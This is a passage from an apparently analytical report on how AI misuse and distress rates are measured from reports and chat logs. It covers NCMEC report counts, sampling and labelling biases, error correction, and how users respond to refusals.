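| × 4 | × 3 | × 0.5 | × 6 |

Abuse as a share of uploads doubles in the second row and halves in the third. OpenAI's published figures fit both rows equally well.

OpenAI could fill in some of these numbers from its logs, but it might still be unable to say what percentage of the rise came from each cause. Suppose its systems used to flag 1,000 abusive images in half a year, and its staff had time to handle 1,000. Then a new upload feature raises the flags to 3,000, new hiring raises the capacity to 3,000, and reports triple. Reports would have stayed at 1,000 with the feature alone, because staff couldn't have handled more, and with the hiring alone, because there would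 have been no more images to handle. Any split of the increase between the two changes would therefore be arbitrary.

The same arithmetic will complicate the figures for the second half of 2026. OpenAI released its new image classifier in November, and Newsroom America reported that the images it flags are about twice as likely to show abuse as those the old tool flagged. If reviewers had been struggling to keep up, they could now review more abusive images in the same time, and reports could rise even if users uploaded no more abusive images than before.

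### Amazon's million reports

Pooled figures are even riskier, because one company's practice can dominate the total. NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to its summary of the yearly figures. In 2025 it received more than 1.5 million. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes 1.1 million of these to Amazon AI Services and says that Amazon's reports contained no actionable information.

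Amazon's reports came from scanning images and videos from the public web before using them to train its own models, not from what people asked an AI model to do. The company reported every possible match. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports and retracted the other 99.60%, which it concluded were false positives. Amazon had scanned billions of items with a threshold deliberately set to catch too much, and abuse images were rare among them.

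Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces a months-long public misunderstanding of AI-related reports to a single checkbox marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's reporting form. A company might tick it for a newly generated image, a text prompt asking for one, or an old photograph in a training set. In July 2025 the *New York Times* cited 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon told Bloomberg in January 2026 that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, which means that at least 78% of the 485,000 did not.

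NCMEC had not corrected the impression. In NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025), a senior official called the increases in several categories alarming. Reports in the AI-related category rose from 6,835 to 440,419 in a year, and the article did not separate out Amazon's share. (Neither NCMEC nor Pfefferkorn explains why this total is lower than the newspaper's.) Amazon also bears responsibility. It told Engadget, in *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the details needed for action. But that did not warn NCMEC that nearly all of the reports would be false positives, which NCMEC told Pfefferkorn it had learned about only in January 2026.

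Excluding Amazon's submissions, NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse imagery. Most of these, about 145,000, involved AI tools that altered existing abuse files without a text prompt. Another 30,000 involved attempts to generate material from uploaded images and prompts, and about 7,000 involved users who generated or possessed AI abuse imagery. In a further 133,000 reports, NCMEC could not tell how the offender had used AI. A journalist could therefore cite 1.5 million, 182,000 or 7,000 from the same year of data, but only the last two figures count what users did.

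NCMEC also uses the term "referral" for any report that contains enough information for the police to act on. A series that counted only AI-related referrals would have excluded Amazon's million reports from the start.

### A wider duty to report

A change in the law can alter every company's figures at once. The REPORT Act, which the US Congress passed in 2024, required companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as child sexual abuse material, and raised the maximum fines for knowingly failing to report. Online platforms submitted 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025.

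NCMEC attributes the rise directly to the Act, and other data support this. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* finds that trafficking referrals rose by about 260% from the first half of 2024 to the second. Of the 32 jurisdictions with enough referrals to compare, 31 had an increase. Trafficking itself is unlikely to have surged in 31 jurisdictions within months, but a US law could raise referrals in all of them because it affects American platforms wherever their users live.

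The Act had a much smaller effect, if any, on reports of enticement, the other crime it covered. Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, trafficking reports rose more than tenfold, from 5,976 to 62,891, while enticement reports rose 77%, from 292,951 to 518,720. Companies were probably already reporting many enticement cases voluntarily, so the new duty would have increased those reports by a smaller proportion. This makes it hard to correct a series by assuming that a legal change raises every category by the same proportion.

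NCMEC believes the new figures give a more realistic picture of how many children traffickers sell online. That is plausible, though the higher fines may also lead companies to report doubtful cases. Even if the 2025 figure is closer to the truth, we can infer almost nothing about whether trafficking grew by comparing it with the 2023 figure, because reporting improved in between.

Counting rules can also make a problem appear to shrink. In 2024, at NCMEC's request, Meta began grouping copies of viral material, so that 100 shares of the same image within 24 hours produce one report instead of 100. Total reports to the CyberTipline fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. According to Fight the New Drug, a campaign group, NCMEC cautions that the drop reflects changes in reporting, including this grouping, and does not mean there was less harm.

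### Fixing the fraction in advance

An analyst who chooses a measure after looking at OpenAI's reports can claim a rise of 79-fold, 23-fold, 20-fold or sixfold, depending on the measure. It is safer to write down the question, then the numerator, denominator and unit, before looking at the trend.

The numerator should count the logged event closest to the question. To measure whether more people are seeking help with fraud, it should count accounts with at least one fraudulent request. Bans are a poor substitute because they also depend on the reviewers. To measure whether the model is giving more help, the numerator should count harmful answers.

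The denominator should include everything that could have become such an event. If the misuse requires an image upload, it should include only accounts that could upload images that week. Including millions of accounts without the feature would make the rate look lower, and the rate would then appear to rise if those accounts later got the feature.

Sometimes it is best to report the total number of harmful answers instead of a rate. If a product's users quadruple and the number of harmful answers per user stays the same, the total also quadruples. A police force planning its fraud unit needs that total.

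The unit matters most when people retry. Among the 100 would-be fraudsters, the tighter policy cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 100% to 9%, but the share of people who succeeded fell only from 100% to 30%. Each failed attempt adds to the total number of requests, so the policy looks better by the first measure the more often people have to try. The share of people who succeed better measures whether someone determined can still get the letter.

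A unit also needs a period and a rule for duplicates. If 0.1% of a stable user base makes a harmful request each week, the share over 26 weeks is 0.1% if they are the same people every week and 2.6% if they are different people each week. The rule for duplicates can change a series just as much. YouTube used to count a channel more than once if it had broken several rules, but since the second quarter of 2025 it has counted each terminated channel once. Google published the date of that change, so readers know not to compare totals from before and after it.

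## Sampling and labelling the logs

After choosing which fraction to track, a developer still can't check every conversation, so it labels a sample and uses the result to estimate the rate for the rest. Mistakes in sampling or labelling can produce a trend even when users' behaviour hasn't changed.

### Traffic outside the sample

OpenAI Signals is a regularly updated set of statistics on how people use ChatGPT. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans between July 2024 and September 2026. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use. It also excludes requests that outside software sends through OpenAI's API.

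OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, which describes the data up to December 2025, lists further exclusions. OpenAI dropped users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. This is reasonable for Signals, which OpenAI built to inform debate about AI and the economy. But excluding banned accounts would badly distort a misuse series, because they contain much of the confirmed misuse and because bans take time, so older months lose more misusers than recent ones. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a model every month, and the developer bans 20% of them within a month and 60% within a year. If it draws the whole series today without banned accounts, it will find 400 misusers in the month a year ago and 800 last month, so misuse will seem to have doubled when it actually stayed the same.

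Leaving out minors matters more for figures on distress. Chakarian (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI released its first report on teen use around October 2026.

Temporary chats can also be missing from a sample. OpenAI says it keeps them out of the user's history and does not use them to improve its models. According to terms.law (2026), a legal information site, OpenAI deletes them after 30 days and may review them only to monitor for abuse. A safety team may be able to count misuse in temporary chats, but only within 30 days of each chat. People with something to hide have a reason to prefer temporary chats, so making the button for them more prominent could lower the misuse rate in a sample that omits them.

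New products can move misuse out of a sample in the same way. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that Codex is probably shifting technical work towards coding agents, which Signals does not cover. Suppose a developer samples only its chatbot, which receives a million messages a week, including 400 that ask for help with malware. The developer then launches a coding agent outside the sample, and 100,000 of the weekly messages move to it, including 300 of the malware requests. The chatbot's measured rate falls from 400 in a million to 100 in 900,000, a drop of 72%, even though people ask for malware as often as before. If the developer adds the agent to its sample a year later, the measured rate will jump, which will be just as misleading. Readers could spot both breaks if the developer reported each product separately and published the share of its total traffic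 that the sample covers each month.

Changes to the logging system can skew the sample. OpenAI found that such changes had altered how many messages it sampled from each day, so it weights the messages to restore each day's true share of the month's total. The effect was minor, with no weight above 1.5.

### Drawing more of the rare cases

Signals uses 100,000 messages a month, which is plenty for common topics such as writing or cooking but far too few for rare harms. If one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample of that size will contain about 10 such messages, and chance alone could easily produce 5 one month and 15 the next.

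Pinterest had the same difficulty with harmful images. Dobi and colleagues describe a system that measures prevalence as a share of each day's views. Existing safety models first give every item a risk score. The system then samples items at random, favouring those with more views or higher scores, and a language model labels the sampled items according to a written policy. The final estimate weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of being sampled, which corrects for the oversampling of risky items.

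In symbols, item i has C views, a risk score s and a chance p of being drawn. In Pinterest's usual setting, p is proportional to C × (s + ε), where ε is a small constant that gives even the safest-looking item some chance. With Y equal to 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

prevalence ≈ Σᵢ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ (Cᵢ / pᵢ),

where both sums run over the items drawn.

A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones. A risk model puts 10,000 conversations in a high-risk group, which contains 900 of the harmful ones. The other 100 are among the remaining 990,000. The developer can label 10,000 conversations. If it samples them at random from the full million, it will find about 10 harmful ones. If it instead samples 5,000 at random from each group, it will find about 450 harmful conversations in the high-risk group, each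 of which stands for 2. In the low-risk group it will find half a harmful conversation on average, and each one found stands for 198. The expected total is 450 × 2 + 0.5 × 198, or about 1,000, which matches the true number.

In the example, the developer finds 45 times as many harmful conversations, but its estimate is only about twice as precise, because each harmful conversation found in the low-risk group adds 198 to the total. At Pinterest, using risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample 6.0-fold, 10.8-fold and 11.4-fold in three policy areas. In a simulation of 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, Dobi and colleagues found that using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample to 1.9% and narrowed the margin of error by 46%. When they favoured high-risk items much more strongly, by raising the scores to the fourth power, violating items made up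 20% of the sample, but the margin of error was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary scores, because a few low-risk items with very large weights dominated every estimate.

With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5.0% to 6.5% in a policy area's prevalence from one week to another. These are relative changes, and the system has an 80% chance of catching one of that size. Dobi and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the smallest detectable weekly change:

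smallest relative change ≈ 0.76 × (daily margin of error ÷ prevalence).

For a chatbot developer that labels 100,000 randomly chosen conversations a day, this is about 12% for a harm found in 0.15% of conversations and 47% for one found in 0.01%. Both figures include only random sampling error. In many of Pinterest's policy areas, the labeller's decisions and shifts in topic cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does, and adding more labels does not reduce either.

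Risk scores become outdated as content changes, which makes the estimated trend noisier but barely shifts it. Dobi and colleagues simulated this by making the scores steadily worse at separating harmful items from harmless ones. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, while the margin of error widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe deterioration. When Pinterest replaces the scoring model, it runs the old and new scores side by side to check that the estimates agree.

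This protection depends on keeping the labeller separate from enforcement. Pinterest's enforcement models supply risk scores, but those scores don't determine which items count as violations, and the labels don't trigger enforcement. If one classifier both removed content and measured what was left, anything it missed would stay up and go uncounted. With a separate labeller, Pinterest can change its threshold for removing content without changing how it measures prevalence.

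### From viewed images to conversations

An AI developer can't simply copy this system. When Pinterest labels an image with a million views, that one label classifies a million views. A chatbot conversation usually has only one reader, so C is 1 and drops out of the formula. Each label then covers one conversation, and the sampling has to rely on the risk score alone.

Conversations also vary in length, so the results depend on whether conversations or messages are sampled. For its first research paper on ChatGPT use, OpenAI drew conversations at random and took one message from each. For Signals, it gave every message the same chance of selection, which changed some of the reported shares. The difference can be large for misuse. If 1% of conversations are harmful and have 20 messages each, while the rest have 5, about 3.9% of messages come from harmful conversations. A new model that encourages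 longer exchanges could therefore raise a rate based on messages even if the number of harmful conversations stayed the same.

Harm may also be visible only across several messages, as when the Russian-language operators asked for malware one step at a time. Signals gives its labeller up to 10 earlier messages as context and cuts each message off at 5,000 characters. That is probably enough to recognise a cooking question, but may not be enough to recognise a malware project split across 40 requests.

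Counting users is harder still, because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a labeller wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations. If a person has 20 conversations a week, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of them is

1 − 0.9995²⁰ ≈ 1.0%.

If a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 conversations, a user who has 20 conversations a week has about a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged that week. That is more than six times OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% for users with signs of suicidal planning. With 30 conversations a week, the chance rises to 1.5%. Growth on that scale is realistic. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The share of users flagged could therefore rise by about half a percentage point just because people use the product more. This calculation assumes that mistakes fall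 at random. They probably cluster on the same people, such as crime novelists, which would make the rise smaller.

To count people, Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users and then sampling what each of them saw, though they leave this design to future work. For a chatbot, the developer would have to label most of a sampled user's conversations, since a smaller sample could easily miss one harmful conversation among 20. The developer would also need people to check the flagged users before counting them.

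### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

If a developer knows how often its labeller errs, it can work back from the measured rate to the true one. For a single kind of use, with measured rate M, true rate p, recall r and false positive rate f, the earlier identity becomes

M = rp + f(1 − p) = f + (r − f)p.

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by r − f gives

p = (M − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works only if the labeller is more likely to flag a harmful item than a harmless one. If M falls below f by chance, the formula gives a negative rate, which analysts usually replace with zero.

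In a hypothetical chatbot's logs, 0.15% of conversations are about real suicidal planning. The labeller flags 85% of these, and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations. The developer then launches a feature for writing fiction, which adds many stories about characters in despair to the logs. The labeller flags some of these stories as real planning, so its false positive rate rises from 0.05% to 0.10%.

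| | False positive rate | Measured rate | Corrected with the current false positive rate | Corrected with the old false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 0.05% | 0.177% | 0.150% | 0.150% |
| After the launch | 0.10% | 0.227% | 0.150% | 0.209% |
| Apparent rise | | 28% | none | 39% |

The measured rate rises by 28% although the number of people planning suicide has not increased. Correcting the rate with up-to-date error rates removes this false rise, but using error rates from before the launch increases it to 39%. A developer that validates its labeller once and keeps using the same error rates could therefore report a larger false rise than if it published the raw figure.

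An error in recall matters much less here than an error in the false positive rate. If the developer assumed a recall of 85% when the true recall was 80%, its corrected rate would be about 6% too low. Measuring the false positive rate also takes a lot of reviewing. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.05% to 0.10%, reviewers would need to check a random sample of about 47,000 harmless conversations from each period.

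Reviewers can catch this particular problem with fewer checks by looking only at the conversations that the labeller flagged. In the example, about 72% of flagged conversations are truly harmful before the launch and 56% after it, a drop that reviewers could detect with a few hundred checks in each period. Multiplying each measured rate by the share that reviewers confirm gives 0.1275% both times, so the labeller is catching the same amount of real distress as before. Dividing by the recall of 85% gives the true rate of 0.15%. The developer still has to estimate recall by searching for missed cases among the conversations that the labeller did not flag, and risk scores can help direct that search.

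Dobi and colleagues draw the sample for checking labels in the same way as the main sample, with the same weights, because error rates measured on test cases chosen for convenience may not hold for real traffic. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate and applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the uncorrected rate. In the example above, that share starts at 28%. Before accepting that a sudden rise in a measured rate is real, Pinterest relabels the same items and has experts check those that most influenced the estimate.

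### OpenAI's mental-health figures

The best-known prevalence figures from a chatbot's logs date from October 2025. OpenAI estimated the following shares for a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of active users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

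Adding the rows would overstate the total because one person may show several signs. The two figures for suicide also use different definitions, and only the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI published neither a recall nor a false positive rate with these estimates, so nobody outside the company can apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. It said that it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. A false positive rate of 0.07% of users would by itself produce the entire figure for psychosis and mania. The real rate is probably lower, but based on the published figures, false positives could still make up a large part of the total.

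OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the model's responses were desirable. This rate doesn't directly measure how well OpenAI's system finds users in distress, so it doesn't show how accurate the prevalence figures are. It is relevant to the company's other claim, that undesirable responses had fallen by 65% to 80%, because specialists often disagreed about which responses were undesirable.

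OpenAI had also updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, 24 days before it published the estimates, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI gave no dates for the traffic behind the estimates. It warned that they might change materially as its definitions, its methods and users' behaviour changed, and that later measurements might not be directly comparable.

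OpenAI does not appear to have published any later prevalence figures. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, reports more than 900 million weekly users but doesn't update the prevalence figures. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), from September, presents a test of how models respond in mental-health conversations. Transluce, an independent research group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants, and found that newer models respond much better when a crisis is obvious. This work can show whether answers have improved, but not whether more people are in distress, because the researchers decide how many distressed users to simulate.

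A single set of estimates provides a baseline but cannot show a trend. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the 0.15% figure stayed constant as ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users to the billion that OpenAI reported in September. If it did, the weekly number of people with signs of suicidal planning rose from 1.35 million to 1.5 million.

### Finding uses that no category covers

Every method so far requires the developer to define the harm in advance. New features tend to attract uses that nobody expected, and a labeller with a fixed list of categories will misclassify or ignore them. Anthropic built Clio partly to find such uses.

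Clio first has a model summarise each conversation and record details such as its language. It turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and a standard algorithm uses these to sort the summaries into groups. A model then gives each group a title and description, and arranges thousands of small groups under broader headings. An analyst can browse the headings, or colour the groups by how often the model refused. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 in 2024.

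Grouping similar conversations can expose misuse that is invisible in any one of them. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a labeller that judged them one at a time would have marked them all as harmless. Investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after its October 2024 launch of a model that could operate a computer, to look for harms that its testers hadn't anticipated.

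To validate Clio, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier than artificial ones, so accuracy on them may well be lower. Anthropic also had a Claude model rate how concerning each real conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group with how often its safety classifiers flagged that group. The correlation was 0.71. The disagreements pointed to likely errors by the classifiers, which flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes but often flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. Because Anthropic treated the Claude ratings as correct for this comparison, it would have missed any mistake that Claude and the classifiers shared.

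Clio also has limits that better models won't remove. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single example of extreme misuse, and Anthropic warns that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. The size of a group is also not a good basis for a trend, because several groups may describe the same behaviour and a new run may divide the conversations differently. A developer that finds a new kind of misuse with Clio should write a definition, build a labeller to match it, and apply the labeller to earlier months too. Otherwise the misuse will appear to have started when someone first noticed it.

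### Labellers whose errors follow the trend

Developers increasingly use language models to label logs, and two models with similar overall scores can differ widely in how much misuse they catch when false flags are limited. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares a new classifier for chat logs with seven other models. On harmful requests, Iris scored 88.8% on F1, a standard measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 88.5%. But when each model could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. A developer that chose between them by F1 and then applied that limit could catch about two-fifths fewer harmful requests.

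Even Iris, the better labeller, would be a poor direct measure of a rare harm. If 0.15% of requests are harmful and Iris wrongly flags 5% of the rest, only about 2% of its flags will be correct. This is acceptable for deciding what reviewers should read first, which is what Ovalle and colleagues designed it for. They advise anyone using it to set thresholds on their own conversations, because false positive rates may differ from those in the tests. Iris works only on English conversations and does not yet cover transcripts of tool-using agents. A developer whose users moved to agents would have to measure Iris's error rates again or find another labeller.

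Upgrading a labeller can cause a break just as large. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single human reviewer on cases that experts had already judged. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14.0 percentage points below the reviewer's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4.0 points above it. Gemini also flagged more harmless items. Switching from Claude to Gemini would have immediately raised the measured rate.

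An unchanged labeller can still create a false trend. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million news comments that people had already rated for toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments with no "you" or related form, and 51% of those with four or more. For an individual human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. People say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are replying to one another. Haiku's labels therefore showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human ratings showed it falling by 0.12 points.

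Yue then replaced "you" with words like "they" in a sample of the comments, which removed 67% of the distortion. This is good evidence that the wording caused most of the distortion. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made the distortion worse, and so did giving it more time to reason.

The standard correction for error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula, more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points per level. The formula divides by the share of toxic comments flagged minus the share of non-toxic comments flagged. Haiku flagged about 65% and 19%, so the formula divided by 0.46, which enlarged every difference between levels, including the false ones. High agreement with human raters did not prevent the problem either. Yue proved that a labeller could score 0.9 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, and flag as many comments as the human raters did, while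 its labels still produced anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. An overall score pools the whole data set, so it cannot show whether the mistakes are concentrated at one end of it.

A misuse trend across months could go wrong in the same way as the comparison across reply levels. For instance, a voice feature might make requests longer and more personal, and a labeller that mistook this style for distress would report a steady rise in distress as the feature spread. The bias against "you" may not carry over to chatbots, since Yue found that the word did not raise Haiku's false positive rate in a set of conversations between people and chatbots. But a developer would still have to test for similar biases. One direct test is to track how often the labeller flags conversations that people have judged harmless. If that share changes from month to month, some of the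 trend comes from the labeller.

Yue proposes having people label a random sample and using their answers to correct the model's predictions. In simulated audits, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. A developer tracking a rare harm would need many more labels, or would have to use risk scores to choose which conversations to label. Toxic comments made up 7.6% of Yue's data, but for a harm that occurs in 0.15% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only one or two examples.

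### Relabelling old conversations

Pinterest takes several precautions against labelling drift. It pins the version of the labelling model where the supplier allows, so the model does not change without warning. It stores the versions of the model, prompt and policy with every label. Before using an update, it tests the update on cases that experts have judged. It also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

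Pinning keeps the labeller the same, but its error rates can still change because they depend on what people write, as happened in the fiction example. The human checks therefore have to use recent conversations. A test set from before the launch would contain few or no stories from the new feature, so the labeller would score as well on it as before.

When a developer replaces its labeller, it can run the new one on old conversations. Suppose the old labeller measured a rate of 0.177% in January, and the new one measures 0.250% in July. The published series would show a rise of 41%. If the new labeller gives 0.227% for the January conversations, the rise on a consistent basis is only 10%. The developer should also run the old labeller on July's conversations. If the old labeller shows a rise of 30% where the new one shows 10%, the error rates of at least one labeller changed between January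 and July, and only human checks can show which figure is closer to the truth. The same procedure works for a new policy definition if the developer applies the new definition to both months.

Only conversations that still exist can be relabelled. By July, users will have deleted some of the January ones, and people with something to hide may delete more than others. If the developer has kept January's labels, it can estimate the effect by recalculating the old labeller's rate on the remaining conversations and comparing it with the original 0.177%. If the new rate is much lower, the relabelled January figure will also be too low, and the rise to July will look too steep. Keeping conversations longer would solve this but reduce users' privacy.

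Human reviewers' standards also change over time, as Meta found when better training raised its measured prevalence. A developer can check for this by mixing some old conversations into each new batch without telling the reviewers which they are. If reviewers now mark more of the old conversations as harmful than reviewers did a year ago, their standard has changed.

Many researchers outside the companies have studied online toxicity using Google's Perspective API, which scores comments automatically. Yue reports that Google stopped admitting new users in February 2026 and will shut down the service at the end of the year. Anyone who wants to continue a series based on Perspective has to run it alongside the replacement before then, because they won't be able to score new comments with Perspective afterwards.

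## Finding out how users respond to refusals and new features

Even a well-sampled and accurately labelled log can be misleading if people change how they write when the product changes. Testing for this requires people whose aims stay the same while the model changes, and an experiment with image generators came close to meeting that condition.

### One task, three image models

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that recruited 2,059 people online in December 2023 and kept 1,893 for the analysis. Each person saw one of 15 pictures and had 25 minutes to reproduce it by writing at least 10 prompts for an image model. Everyone earned $4, and people whose best image was in the top fifth earned another $8. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three OpenAI systems without saying which: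 DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model silently rewriting every prompt.

People using DALL-E 3 without prompt rewriting wrote prompts 24% longer on average than people using DALL-E 2, and the gap widened with each attempt. Nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra length was probably description rather than padding. The DALL-E 3 images were also closer to the target by 0.0164 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1, a small gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

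The researchers then used replay, which means running requests written for one version of a model on another version. If Q(model, prompts) is the average similarity when a model runs a given group's prompts, the gain splits into two parts:

total gain = [Q(new, old prompts) − Q(old, old prompts)] + [Q(new, new prompts) − Q(new, old prompts)].

The first bracket is the effect of the better model on unchanged prompts, which was 0.0084, or 51% of the gain. The second is the effect of rewording the prompts, which was 0.0079, or roughly the other half.

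This even split depends on counting the model change before the rewording. When Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 3 group's prompts on DALL-E 2, the images were only 0.0020 better than those from the original DALL-E 2 prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting the rewording first would therefore credit it with about 12% of the gain and the model with 88%. The new wording helped only on a model that could make use of it, so rewording's share of the gain is not a fixed measure of how much people adapt.

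Silently rewriting users' prompts cut the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58%, partly because the language model added details that nobody had asked for. It also complicates logging, because the image model no longer receives the text that the user typed. If a developer starts storing the rewritten version, that creates a break in the data series even if users type exactly what they typed before.

The experiment shows that people with the same goal can write noticeably different requests to different models within half an hour, without knowing that the models differ. It provides little evidence about how people react to refusals, because the task was harmless, people had a financial reason to keep trying, and the researchers left out some prompts that had triggered safety filters. Adding detail gets better results from a better image model, so people described more. Someone who is refused a fake bank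 letter has a reason to reveal less. More detail might make requests easier to label and less detail would make them harder, so the results can't be used to predict how a misuse rate will change.

### Sticky habits

Outside the laboratory, people seem to adapt less. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months in 2024. Users as a group wrote increasingly complex messages and took on harder tasks, but individuals changed little. The complexity of a person's messages rose by 6% to 10% over their time on the service, about a third as much as in the whole population. Most of the trend came from newcomers who wrote differently from the start. A developer that sees new wording spread through its logs should therefore check whether existing users changed (behavioural drift) or different people arrived (population drift).

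People may change how they phrase requests when the model changes. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 7,955 people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. They separated what people asked for from how they phrased it, and found that phrasing settled within three to five sessions. But among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, phrasing in the first GPT-4 sessions differed from the last GPT-3.5 sessions by much more than those last sessions differed from one another. Zhu and colleagues had no matching group that stayed on GPT-3.5, so some of this difference could be due to the passage of time.

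The two studies are compatible. Hicke and Tomlinson measured broad features such as sentence length and type of task, which would barely change if a person swapped a few revealing words for vaguer ones. If first habits last, newcomers also matter out of proportion to their number. Someone who joins after a developer has tightened its refusals may learn to ask less directly in the first week and never try asking plainly.

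### After a failed request

Research on people who don't get what they asked for began with simpler assistants. *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants* (Sano, Kaji and Sassano, 2017) examined 1,000 pairs of similar consecutive requests to a Japanese assistant. Only 1.4% of the assistant's errors in these pairs were cases in which it could not perform the action, whereas another study had found that such cases made up 14% of all errors in an assistant. Sano and colleagues concluded that people who learn that an action is impossible tend to give up instead of rewording their request. This is plausible, but the two figures come from different systems.

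In *Analyzing and Simulating User Utterance Reformulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Wang and Balog (2022) had 150 people ask chatbots for films, music or travel plans. When a chatbot misunderstood, persistent users typically rephrased, then simplified, then gave up. The researchers had told participants to keep trying, so the study can't show how many people would persist on their own. Users also have reason to clarify a request that was misunderstood, but someone with a harmful aim may respond to a refusal by making the request less clear.

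Refusals by modern chatbots are a better guide, and two studies from 2026 examine them in public logs. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers almost the same prompt. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what people did next in the two cases, which comes close to an experiment. Thirteen combinations of model and data set gave precise enough estimates. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the person sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

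A simple comparison of refused and answered conversations would often have overstated how much refusals discourage people from continuing. For one model, Koala-13b, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only 3 points less likely once Kireyev had adjusted for the content of the prompt. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies, so a developer that sees refused users leave could easily overestimate the effect of its refusals.

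Kireyev also had a language model classify 3,046 messages that people sent straight after a refusal. Among those that weren't blank, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, 20% tried to pressure or manipulate the model, 10% changed the subject and 8% complained. Repeating or rephrasing isn't specific to refusals, since 83% of messages after a successful answer also repeated or refined the request. Attempts at pressure or manipulation distinguish the two situations better, since they made up only 6.5% of messages after an answer. In one data set, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank. These made the model reply again, so a retry counter that skips blank messages would miss those retries.

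These percentages cover only people who continued in the same conversation, which leaves out a great deal. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) linked 100,200 pairs of story prompts in WildChat in which one was an edited or repeated version of the other. In 94% of the pairs, the two prompts were in different conversations. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal were identical resends within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. Roughly half of the resending after refusals would therefore have happened without a refusal.

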